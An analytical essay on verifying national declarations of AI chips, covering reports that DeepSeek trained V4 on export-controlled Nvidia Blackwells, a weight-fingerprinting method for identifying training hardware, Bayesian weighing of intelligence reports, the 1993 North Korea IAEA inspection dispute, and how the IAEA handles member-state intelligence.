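On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model, not yet released, on Blackwells, and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official also said that the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) described the official's account as the government's confirmation that DeepSeek had used the chips.

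The official would not say how the government got this information or how DeepSeek got the chips. The article also did not give the number of chips or an address. Readers could not tell whether the accusation came from an intercepted message, from someone at DeepSeek, or partly from the people who had already spoken to The Information. Two former White House officials nevertheless treated the accusation as fact and used it to argue against selling China other chips.

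Nvidia declined to comment this time, and DeepSeek again did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposes "drawing ideological lines, overstretching the concept of national security" and the politicisation of trade and technology. It neither confirmed nor denied that the chips were there. The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she was not aware of the specific case, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news.

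Reuters had expected the model within about a week, but DeepSeek released it two months later as V4. DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train V4 (Fortune, 2026), while Huawei claimed only that its chips had done some of the training (GDN Online). ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* concluded that the company had still trained the model on Nvidia chips, but described DeepSeek as limited to the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. If ChinaTalk's account is correct, the American official was wrong.

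Technical evidence appeared in November, when Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DeepSeek lets anyone download V4's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. The chip generates these on many processor cores at once, so their pattern depends on how many cores it has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original pattern. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of settings for patterns that matched the traces in the weights.

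The smaller version of V4 matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and the larger version matched one with 152. Sigma measures how far a result lies outside random variation, and chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma. For V4 and four other Chinese models, the strongest matches were between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

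This pattern is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, as the official said. If the company tried to remove every indicator, it missed this one. The pattern shows only which kind of chip generated the starting numbers. DePue infers that the same kind did the training, but Huawei chips could still have done some of it.

But the analysis does not show where the Blackwells were. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and use them remotely, and a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that American officials feared a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms buy the chips through subsidiaries abroad. The location matters because each country's baseline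 declaration covers the chips on its own territory, so China's would include chips in Inner Mongolia but not those in Thailand. If DeepSeek rented its Blackwells abroad, China's declaration could be complete without them.

The larger version of V4 matched the GB200 or GB300, which fits poorly with the December 2025 account. Nvidia sells these chips mainly in large racks, not in the eight-chip servers that the dealers reportedly preferred. This could mean DeepSeek trained the model abroad, but the rack that Shuoyao pledged was of this type and was in China.

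DePue estimates that the larger version needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, though anything from 750 to 6,000 is possible. Each Blackwell does a little more than twice the work of an H100, so the central estimate is roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents. A separate cluster of that size would be smaller than those *How to Catch a GPU* says satellites can reliably detect.

The Blackwells might be inside a larger data centre that China has declared. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a data centre that the company is building in the same region. China could declare such a site and all its Huawei chips. If one of the halls also held 2,500 Blackwells, they would add less than 2% to the number of chips there, and the site would look much the same in a satellite image. To find them, a foreign intelligence service would need someone who had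 been inside or a copy of the site's equipment records.

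## How much a report should change the estimate

Someone who has been inside a building can still misunderstand what is there, or lie about it. A service that hears of a hidden cluster therefore has to decide how far one person's word should change its estimate. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that goes back to the clergyman Thomas Bayes, supplies the arithmetic. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes how the CIA, where he was an analyst, tested the rule on intelligence problems during the Cold War. He writes it in terms of odds:

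R = P × L

P is the odds that the accusation is true before the report arrives, called the prior odds. L is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the accusation is true than if it is false. R is the revised odds. If a foreign army is twice as likely to move troops to a border when it is planning a war as when it is not, news of the move has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles the odds that it is planning one.

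### One report about one building

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence service thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain building hides a cluster of AI chips. The service reports a cluster 60% of the time when there is one. It also reports a cluster 6% of the time when there is none, because an informant has mistaken ordinary servers for AI chips or passed on a rumour.

A 5% chance equals odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 6, or 10, so one report changes the odds to 10 to 19, a chance of about 34%.

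A report from such a service is still more likely to be false than true. Among 1,000 buildings like this one, 50 would hide a cluster. The service would report 30 of those, along with 57 of the 950 that have no hidden cluster, so only 30 of its 87 reports would be correct.

The service would gain more from reducing false alarms than from finding more clusters. If it found every cluster but still gave false alarms 6% of the time, a report would raise the chance of an undeclared cluster to only 47%. If it halved its false alarm rate but still missed 40% of clusters, a report would raise the chance to 51%.

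Public statistics can supply real likelihood ratios for a few kinds of evidence, though nobody has statistics on how often a frightened engineer exaggerates. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an American survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. If every cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needed such a tower, seeing one on a small building would have a likelihood ratio of about 33. On a large building the ratio would be only about 2.3, so a cluster would be easier to hide there. Zlotnick notes that practical-minded analysts longed for evidence of this kind, whose probability anyone can look up, and expected more from it than from any formal method.

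### When a second report adds nothing

A second service also reports a cluster in the building. It reports 50% of real clusters and raises a false alarm in 10% of innocent cases, so its ratio is 5. If it got its information independently of the first service, the odds of a cluster rise to 50 to 19, or a chance of about 72%.

But the second service may have heard the story from the first, or from the same electrician through a cousin abroad. It would then have sent its report whether or not the building held any chips, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 34%. This is circular reporting, in which analysts receive one claim by several routes and mistake it for several confirmations.

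Even a suspicion that the second service copied the first removes most of the value of its report. If the chance of copying is 50%, the report raises the estimate from 34% to only about 42%.

Under NATO's grading rules, analysts can give information the top mark, "confirmed by other sources", only when they are certain that its origin is separate from that of the other reports. That is hard to establish when intelligence services conceal their sources even from allies. It can be hard with public evidence too. The *Financial Times* reported that dealers in China sold about $1 billion of smuggled chips in a few months of 2025, many of them in Supermicro servers. Epoch AI could not tell how many of those servers later appeared in the Supermicro indictment.

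Independent sources who agree can be persuasive even when each is unreliable. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of how intelligence services treat informants, gives the example of two people who each guess at a seven-digit code and come up with the same number. Neither is reliable, but the chance of a coincidental match is one in ten million. Similarly, if two informants who have never met pick the same hall out of 1,000 candidates, chance is a poor explanation. They may still have read the same rumour, and the paper warns that an adversary can plant several sources who agree.

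Two accurate observations can also provide much of the same evidence. A heavy power line and a large cooling plant would each be surprising at a warehouse, but an ordinary data centre needs both. Once analysts have concluded from the power line that the building is some kind of data centre, the cooling plant hardly helps them decide whether it contains AI chips. Zlotnick found the same problem in warnings of war. By the time troops moved to the border, analysts had often concluded from earlier threats that the aggressor was at least applying pressure, and troop movements were almost as consistent with a bluff as with an invasion.

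### A reader who suspects invention

The estimate so far assumes that the service is honest, though it may be mistaken. Suppose another government receives the service's report and suspects that the service would invent a report one time in five when it has seen nothing. The service would then report a cluster in 68% of cases where one exists: the 60% it detects, plus a fifth of the remaining 40%. It would also report one in about 25% of innocent cases. The ratio between the two rates falls from 10 to about 2.7, and the chance of a cluster is about 13%.

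| How often the accuser would invent a report | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a cluster after one report |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 34% |
| 1 time in 20 | 5.8 | 23% |
| 1 time in 5 | 2.7 | 13% |
| 1 time in 2 | 1.5 | 7% |

Two honest states can therefore disagree about the same report without either making an arithmetic mistake. An ally of the accuser may think an estimate of 34% is plenty to justify an inspection, while a rival, who can think of motives for a false accusation, arrives at 13% and calls the inspection harassment.

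To persuade a suspicious reader further, the accuser has to hand over evidence that the reader can check, such as a shipping record or an image. Better spying is not enough. Even if the accuser's intelligence service found every undeclared cluster and never made an honest mistake, the reader would still expect an invented report in a fifth of the cases where the declaration is complete. The likelihood ratio therefore could not exceed 5, and the chance that the declaration is incomplete could not exceed 21%.

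Readers can also discount a report twice without noticing. In 1962 Cuban refugees said they had seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. Zlotnick suggests that an analyst who doubted them may have done so because he thought Moscow would never be so foolish as to send missiles. The low prior already reflected that belief, so discounting the witnesses for the same reason counts it twice. *From Unreliable Sources* gives a similar example from 1973, when Israeli intelligence disregarded human sources who warned that Egypt would attack. It also describes the opposite error, in which services believed trusted informants about mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq without first asking how plausible the laboratories were.

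### What silence is worth

Scher and Thiergart expect spies, leaks and interviews to add confidence that a country has no secret data centres. How much they add depends on whether the sources would have noticed a secret data centre.

In another invented example, the prior chance that a region hides a cluster is 20%, and an intelligence service searches the region and finds nothing. If the search had an 80% chance of detecting a cluster that was there, the odds of a hidden cluster fall from 1:4 to 1:20, or a chance of about 5%. If it had only a 10% chance of detecting one, the chance of a hidden cluster falls only to about 18%.

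How much a search reveals can depend on the kind of site. In the satellite analysis behind the figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. If that program found nothing, the result would be reassuring only about large sites.

Many weak searches can together change the estimate substantially. If ten independent searches, each with a 10% chance of success, all failed, the 20% would fall to about 8%. But ten satellite passes over a cluster in a basement count as one search, because whatever hides the cluster from the first pass also hides it from the rest.

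The verification body has less information than the services, because it hears only what governments choose to pass on. Suppose a service would see the cluster 80% of the time, but its government would share the finding only half the time, for fear of exposing the source. If the body hears no report, its estimate that the cluster exists should fall from 20% to about 13%. The service itself may have seen nothing, which would put the figure at about 5%, or it may have found the cluster and its government may have withheld the finding.

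### A total is not an address

The 5% prior for the building can come from evidence about the national total. If trade records suggest ten hidden clusters in a country with 200 suitable buildings, each building starts at 5%. If new smuggling cases raise the expected number of clusters to 20, each building starts at 10%, and the report with a ratio of 10 lifts the chance to 53% instead of 34%. The smuggling cases make a tip about any one building more believable, even though they do not point to a particular one.

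If inspectors open the building and find it empty, that barely changes the probability that the whole declaration is complete. The trade records still imply ten clusters, so the probability that each of the other 199 buildings holds one rises from 5% to 5.03%. The empty building matters more if the accusation was itself the main reason to think that any chips were missing.

Reports about places also go out of date faster than reports about totals, because a state can truck chips out of a building in a few days, while the number of chips in the country changes slowly. Zlotnick observes that evidence about a government's current policy similarly loses value as the weeks pass, because governments change their minds.

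*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) shows how much it helps to know the address of hidden chips. It considers chips hidden in small groups, or "islands", at sites that already use a lot of electricity. An island of 2,000 chips draws 3.3 megawatts, and the paper estimates that fewer than a thousand US sites are large enough for this to be under a fifth of their load. It then estimates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one island.

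If there are 1,000 possible hosts and ten islands of undeclared chips, inspectors would need about 260 random inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one island. If there is only one island, they would need 950. With ten islands, a random inspection has a 1% chance of success, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the chance at the named site to about 9%. Inspectors would probably still find nothing there, but they would be about nine times as likely to succeed as at a random site. Splitting the chips into smaller islands also puts the cheater at risk, because there are more islands to find and finding any one exposes the scheme.

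### Grading the source

Real intelligence services seldom know their equivalents of the 60% and the 6%. Many grade reports with the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed in the Second World War. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the information gets a number from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable). An F or a 6 means that the analyst cannot judge the source or the information, respectively.

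The grades do not translate into a likelihood ratio. *From Unreliable Sources* objects that some analysts take reliability to mean the chance of getting the report if the event happened, while others take it to mean the chance that the event happened given the report. In the invented example, these chances are 60% and 34%. Neither is a likelihood ratio, and neither shows how often the source raises false alarms. The paper adds that most reports apparently get a B2, which sounds favourable without committing the analyst to much. An adversary can also give a source a good record by feeding it many true but minor facts before an important false one.

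Readers of the grades are also inconsistent. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe an older experiment in which US Army captains used reports with different grades to choose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. The captains also gave a separate probability for each grade. In about a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted the choice or failed to support it.

A service could try to measure its own rates. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends methods from medicine, where researchers compare doctors' judgements with what turned out to be wrong with the patient. That works if the truth eventually comes out, but a service that wrongly clears a building may never learn of its mistake. No state has yet made a chip declaration to practise on, either. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which applies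 linked probabilities of this kind to nuclear inspections, also has little past data to draw on.

The estimate may therefore have to be a range. If the prior for the building could be anything from 1% to 10%, a report with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it to between 9% and 53%.

### What "likely" leaves out

Governments usually receive conclusions in words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the US Director of National Intelligence sets for American agencies, assigns a percentage range to each phrase used to express likelihood. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" 55 to 80%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%.

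In these rules, confidence is separate from likelihood and concerns the basis for the judgement, including the quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing the two.

People still confuse likelihood with confidence. A research paper from the National Intelligence University, which uses information up to April 2019 and became public in 2024, criticizes the rules for never defining high, moderate and low confidence. All the agencies looked mainly at the quality of sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and senior officials had trouble understanding what they were reading. The paper calls it nonsensical for an analyst to judge that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen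 but have low confidence in that judgement.

An outsider cannot work out how strong the evidence is even from the clearer term, "likely". The term describes the revised odds, R, so calculating L also requires the agency's P. If the agency started from 5%, it needed evidence with a ratio between 23 and 76 to reach "likely", but a ratio between 3 and 9 was enough if it started from 30%. An outsider whose own prior is 5% could therefore end up anywhere from 13% to 80% after hearing "likely".

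The agency's starting point may also include reports that the outsider has already received from another ally. Adding the agency's conclusion to those reports would count them twice.

One possible remedy comes from the CIA's trials, in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, while a computer stored the prior odds and did the multiplication. A state could similarly tell the verification body how strong its evidence is and let the body apply its own prior. Critics within the CIA argued that analysts would never agree on exact figures. Supporters replied that analysts disagreed just as much when they used words, but the disagreement was harder to see. The results were mixed. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of three such studies, calls the one on the Middle East the least satisfying.

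When the accuser and the accused are rivals, the accuser's ratio would also leave out the possibility that the accuser is lying, so the body would have to allow for that itself. A government that sent a ratio of 10 without supporting evidence would be asking the body to assume that the government never invents reports.

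## North Korea in 1993: satellite images before the IAEA board

In 1992 the United States, which was still technically at war with North Korea, gave the IAEA satellite images of the country. The agency had some independent grounds for trusting the images, because its own inspectors had already found inconsistencies in North Korea's nuclear declaration. The dispute that followed is probably the closest precedent for a government accusing a rival of leaving chips out of a baseline declaration.

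### One hundred grams of plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement, which sets the terms for inspections, took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its initial report, the nuclear counterpart of a baseline declaration. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts the declared plutonium at about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb.

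North Korea said it had obtained this plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, by reprocessing a few damaged fuel rods from the small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used fuel and leaves radioactive waste. North Korea did it in an unfinished plant that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

At first North Korea cooperated a good deal with the inspectors. It invited agency officials to visit any site, declared or not. It also let inspectors take samples of the plutonium and the waste, and take wipe samples from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium.

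North Korea apparently did not realise how much the samples would reveal. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* is an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. In it, a former IAEA official identified in the transcript only as Demetrius recalls that the agency's work in Iraq had suddenly given it much better methods of analysis. North Korea agreed to the sampling because it did not know about these methods, and learned of them later "with great anguish".

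### What the samples showed

The agency's laboratory in Austria and partner laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples. Albright describes three results that did not fit the declaration.

The first discrepancy concerned the dates of reprocessing. Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, forms of an element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly purified plutonium contains almost none. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three about 16. The ratios in material from the glove boxes pointed to separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

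The second result was that the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the declared plutonium. This share grows the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should contain the same share. The plant had apparently processed other fuel as well.

The agency also calculated that the fuel had undergone more irradiation than North Korea claimed, which again implied more plutonium.

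North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly allowed for differences in irradiation between rods. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. North Korea had hidden a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel came from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor, but it might have hidden several kilograms if the fuel came from the small reactor at Yongbyon. Albright, who also drew on intelligence, estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

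### Looking for the waste

In April 1993, Hans Blix, then director general of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that North Korea's declared plutonium and declared waste were like two gloves that did not match (IAEA, 1993). If both were real, there had to be other plutonium that matched the known waste, and other waste that matched the known plutonium.

Waste was a better thing to look for than the plutonium itself. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, Albright's figure of 6 to 13 kilograms would have meant 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres of waste, enough at the upper end to roughly fill an Olympic swimming pool, and North Korea would have needed a purpose-built store to hold it.

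American satellite images showed two possible waste sites at Yongbyon. One was an outdoor site with round and square holes in a concrete structure, a layout the agency knew from the Soviet-designed waste store at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Later images showed that North Korea had covered the site with earth, removed the access road, and planted trees and shrubs. The declared waste site nearby was new and had hardly been used.

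The other candidate was a building about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early images showed two storeys. In later ones, workers had piled earth against the lower storey, so the building seemed to have only one. The images also showed two trenches between the building and the laboratory, which could have held waste pipes.

Agency officials had already been inside this building without finding the lower storey. According to a talk in Albright (2000), *Presentations by David Albright*, they asked to see it in September 1992, and their hosts took them to a coal plant instead. They refused the substitute, waited over a weekend and got in on Monday, but had to leave their instruments at a checkpoint. They saw military equipment and freshly moved earth. Afterwards the inspectors disagreed about whether the building was a waste site.

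Albright's two accounts differ on whether American information guided that visit. His 1994 article puts the visit before the agency received the intelligence, but in the talk he said that Washington had told the agency where to go. Blix's briefing suggests that both could be partly right, because a third party had already supplied information about the sites but the agency saw the images of the lower storey only later.

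### Why the agency needed both

Without the images, the agency would have known that something was missing but not where to look. Access alone was little help, as the officials on the September visit may have walked across the roof of a waste store without knowing it.

The images alone would also have been weak evidence. They showed buried structures at a nuclear centre, but a government may bury a structure for military reasons. The samples made the nuclear explanation much more likely before anyone looked at an image. If the images had a likelihood ratio of 10, they would raise a 5% suspicion to only 34%, but if the samples had already raised the suspicion to 50%, the images would raise it to 91%.

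The samples mattered most to governments that distrusted Washington. A government that thought the United States would forge such images one time in five might lower the likelihood ratio from 10 to 2.7, as in the earlier example of the invented report. Starting from a probability of 50%, it would still reach 73%.

This works only if the distrustful reader accepts the samples. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), by a retired CIA analyst, notes that American experts helped evaluate them, so the two kinds of evidence were not completely independent. But North Korea had handed over the material itself, from its own plant.

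### The request of 9 February

The agency first tried to avoid a formal confrontation. Blix raised the discrepancies with North Korea's atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, in Vienna at the end of November 1992. He asked for an informal visit to both sites under the earlier invitation. A delegation went to Pyongyang in January. North Korea said the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work.

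On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, relying on articles of the safeguards agreement that are reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). One of them, Article 73(b), permits such an inspection if the agency considers the information from the state, including its explanations, inadequate for the agency's task. Blix therefore had to show only that the agency could not confirm the declaration with the information it had, not that North Korea had hidden plutonium.

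Article 77 was more restrictive. It required the agency and North Korea to consult, and gave the agency access to extra places only "in agreement with" North Korea. If they could not agree, the matter could go to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that directs the agency. The board could declare that access was "essential and urgent" and call on North Korea to grant it, but could not force it to comply.

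### The session with the pictures

North Korea sent Choi and a team of experts to Vienna for talks on 20 and 21 February. They discussed how the reactor had operated but still refused access. The board took up the matter the next day in closed session because the presentation included confidential safeguards information. Agency staff went through the discrepancies and then showed the satellite images.

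Demetrius remembers how unusual the presentation was. Board members had until then mainly made statements and debated, but this time they had to "sit quietly" while the staff presented the evidence against one country and showed them the waste site before and after earth and trees covered it.

Another speaker in the PNNL oral history, identified only as Rich, argues that showing the board third-party information for the first time mattered more than political support for the special inspection request. The agency already had the authority to make that request, so he thinks people remember the meeting for the wrong reason. Previously, the board had held that the agency's staff should not use information that only some states could provide. Afterwards, it was understood that the staff would accept such information routinely.

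Documents show that the board saw the satellite images in February 1993, although Rich places the session in March. Blix told the Security Council only weeks later that the board had seen them at its meeting of 22 to 25 February. North Korea, which had no reason to support Blix's account, also dated the slide show to February. The board met again on 18 March, and Rich may have combined the two meetings.

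His larger claim fits the evidence, with two qualifications. First, the agency had already used American intelligence in Iraq, though under a special mandate from the Security Council and not as part of ordinary safeguards. Second, the board accepted the use of intelligence without writing down a rule. Its resolution of 25 February does not mention third-party information and cites only the discrepancies that came from inspections and sample analysis.

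### From the resolution to the finding of non-compliance

On 25 February the board adopted the resolution without a vote, calling access to the two sites essential and urgent and asking Blix to report back within a month. On 10 March, Choi replied that North Korea could not consider receiving inspectors for the time being. The United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a large joint military exercise, and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war". On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

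Withdrawal requires three months' notice. On 18 March the board confirmed that the safeguards agreement remained in force in the meantime and that North Korea still had to cooperate. North Korea continued to refuse, and on 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

The board found that North Korea had broken its duty to cooperate, and separately that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons. It did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium or that the two sites contained waste. Refusing the inspection was itself a violation, and the board could establish it from an exchange of telexes without knowing what was buried at Yongbyon. Similarly, if an agreement on AI chips obliged states to admit inspectors, the parties could find that a state had broken it by refusing an inspection, without proving that the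 suspected hall contained a cluster.

### North Korea's objections

In its statement of 12 March, North Korea said that the agency was acting on "intelligence information" that the United States had fabricated. It said that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts" of a country at war with North Korea and would begin to expose all of the North's military installations. Washington, it said, would demand "the opening of one military site today and another tomorrow". North Korea also complained that the agency had ignored its demand for inspections of American nuclear bases in South Korea.

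North Korea added a legal argument in a later memorandum, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Dated 20 April 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). It pointed out that neither the agency's statute nor the safeguards agreement provided for the use of a third country's intelligence. It also accused agency officials of passing confidential inspection data to the United States and other hostile governments. In talks in September 1993, it had demanded that the agency apologise and drop all the resolutions about the special inspection and non-compliance, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993).

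The legal argument against using foreign intelligence is weaker than it sounds, because the agreement neither mentioned nor forbade it, and Article 73(b) let the agency judge whether it knew enough. Blix answered that the agency could not ignore information about possible waste sites once its own samples had shown that waste was missing.

North Korea could easily have tested the charge that the images were forged. If there was no lower storey, a short visit with instruments would have embarrassed Washington and the agency. Blix offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples. North Korea's refusal is therefore some evidence against it, but not proof, because a government that expected one inspection to lead to many more would have had a reason to refuse even if it had nothing to hide at the sites.

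### The question that nobody settled

The special inspection never took place. In June 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it would have taken effect, and then accepted only limited inspections at its declared facilities.

The agency had one other way to investigate the past. The Yongbyon reactor still held about 8,000 fuel rods, and North Korea said nearly all of them had been there since the reactor started up in 1986. Inspectors could have checked this claim by measuring a few hundred rods from known positions. If most of the rods had been loaded later, North Korea must have removed earlier ones and could have extracted their plutonium.

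In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from the reactor without the safeguards the IAEA had asked for. It had said the job would take two months, but by using a new machine and working around the clock, it removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods later in the storage pond, where nobody could have told which part of the reactor they came from. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), Blix reported in early June that the chance to select rods was lost and that the damage was irreversible.

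American intelligence could not settle the matter either. According to Froscher, a US estimate of November 1993 reportedly put the odds that North Korea already had one or two bombs at better than even, but the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Froscher also quotes Donald Gregg, a former CIA station chief in Seoul, who called North Korea the longest-running failure in the history of American espionage. He meant that the United States had failed to recruit human sources, so there were none to supplement the chemical analysis and satellite images in this case.

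After former American president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June 1994, the United States and North Korea negotiated the Agreed Framework, which they signed that October. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for two modern power reactors and fuel oil. The text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, required North Korea to let the agency verify its initial report only once a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before key nuclear parts arrived. Albright explained in 2000 that the newly unloaded fuel contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs, so keeping North Korea from extracting it seemed more urgent than finding out what it had done before 1992. People expected to return to that question in about five years.

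The reactor project fell behind, and 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the main issues. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. The IAEA says it has never been able to verify that North Korea's initial report was correct and complete.

The outdoor waste site stayed buried for three decades, and North Koreans sometimes farmed on top of it. In March 2023, satellite images showed digging there. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) warned that North Korea might be about to demolish the old structure or build over it, either of which would make it harder to verify what had happened.

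### Chips keep no such record

If inspectors get access to the waste, they may still be able to use it to answer the question of 1992. *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) simulated two histories of the reactor, one in which North Korea removed the whole core in 1989 and one in which the first core stayed in until 1994. The method used eight isotope ratios from the mixed waste and identified the correct history both times. It estimated total plutonium production at about 83 kilograms in the first case and 79 in the second. It also showed when the inspectors' initial assumptions about the fuel were wrong, which could expose a false declaration. The simulations assume that all the waste went into a single tank that inspectors can sample.

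The undeclared plutonium left traces at Yongbyon because it had passed through the same glove boxes as the declared plutonium. Chips offer no comparable evidence, since undeclared chips in another city leave no mark on the declared ones.

The closest equivalent for AI chips is the pattern that DePue found in the weights of DeepSeek's V4. If a state declared no Blackwell chips and a company there released a model with that pattern, the declaration and the model would not match, like Blix's mismatched gloves. But, as with V4, the pattern would not show where the chips were. DePue also needed weights that anyone could download, and a secret government project would not publish its weights.

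Chips are also much easier to move than a buried waste store. Almost five months passed between the visit to the building in September 1992 and the formal request in February 1993, and the images still showed where to look. A state could move a cluster of chips several times in that period. It might leave behind power lines and cooling equipment that it would have to explain, but inspectors would not find the chips.

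In 1993, a government that distrusted the American satellite images could still look at measurements of material from North Korea's own plant. With chips, the first sign that something was missing would more likely come from sales records. If the United States accused China of hiding Nvidia chips, both those records and the satellite images would probably come from the United States, and China could dismiss them together.

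## How the IAEA receives and tests intelligence from member states

After the board session of February 1993, the IAEA could use foreign intelligence in its ordinary work, but it still had to decide which intelligence to believe. It has since developed a routine for doing so, and a body that checked chip declarations would need something similar. The longest test of the routine has been Iran. Foreign services supplied much of the case against Iran, and the agency spent two decades working out how much of it was true.

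### What the rules allow

Under Article VIII of the IAEA Statute, each member "should" give the agency whatever information the member judges helpful, but "shall" give it scientific results obtained with the agency's help. A government that spots a secret enrichment plant in a satellite image therefore breaks no rule by not reporting it.

The safeguards agreements give the agency a reason to want intelligence from member states. IAEA (2011), a report on Iran, notes that the board has confirmed many times since 1992 that these agreements require the agency to check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

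The IAEA wrote its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) after member states questioned the agency's methods. The document is the fullest description of how the agency handles intelligence from member states. It defines third-party information as anything a state, organisation or individual volunteers about another state. This includes reports of suspicious purchases and refused exports, and information that governments collect "through national means", which in practice means intelligence.

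The IAEA says on its web page *Information collection and evaluation* that third-party information is a very small part of what it holds. Most of the rest comes from the inspected states. Each year they send about 700,000 entries in nuclear material accounts and 2,100 declarations under the Additional Protocol. The agency also receives about 150 reports of refused purchase enquiries each year, but it gives no figure for intelligence reports.

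Third-party information can matter a great deal even though it is a small share of what the IAEA receives. The agency spent a decade on one set of documents about Iran, while a typical accounting entry only confirms what earlier entries suggested. The agency admits that some third-party information lacked credibility and some was accurate, but it does not say how much of each, so outsiders cannot judge how far to trust the next report.

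### From the handover to the board

*IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, by Jenkins, the British ambassador to the agency from 2001 to 2006, quotes two former agency officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, on how governments hand over intelligence. They say a government usually gives the material, on paper or electronically, to a special assistant in the director general's office or to the head of the safeguards department. Otherwise, it invites officials to a closed briefing at its embassy, where they may see a document without getting a copy to examine.

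The agency then restricts who can read the material. It keeps paper copies in safes in secure offices, and electronic copies on a network that is separate from its main one and logs all activity. Staff get access only if their duties require it, and they sign a confidentiality undertaking that still binds them after they leave. The statute forbids them to take instructions from any government, including their own.

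Next, specialists judge whether the source is credible and whether the technical content makes sense. They may also question the government that supplied the material, though no rule obliges it to answer. In the Iranian case, agency staff met the supplier several times to ask where the documents came from and what forensic tests it had run on them.

The material then goes to a state evaluation group. The agency has one for every state with a safeguards agreement, made up of specialists in subjects such as enrichment, satellite images and trade data. The group compares the material with the state's declarations, inspection results and other states' reports. For example, if one state reports exporting uranium and the receiving state reports no import, the group has a discrepancy to investigate. A departmental committee reviews the group's reports.

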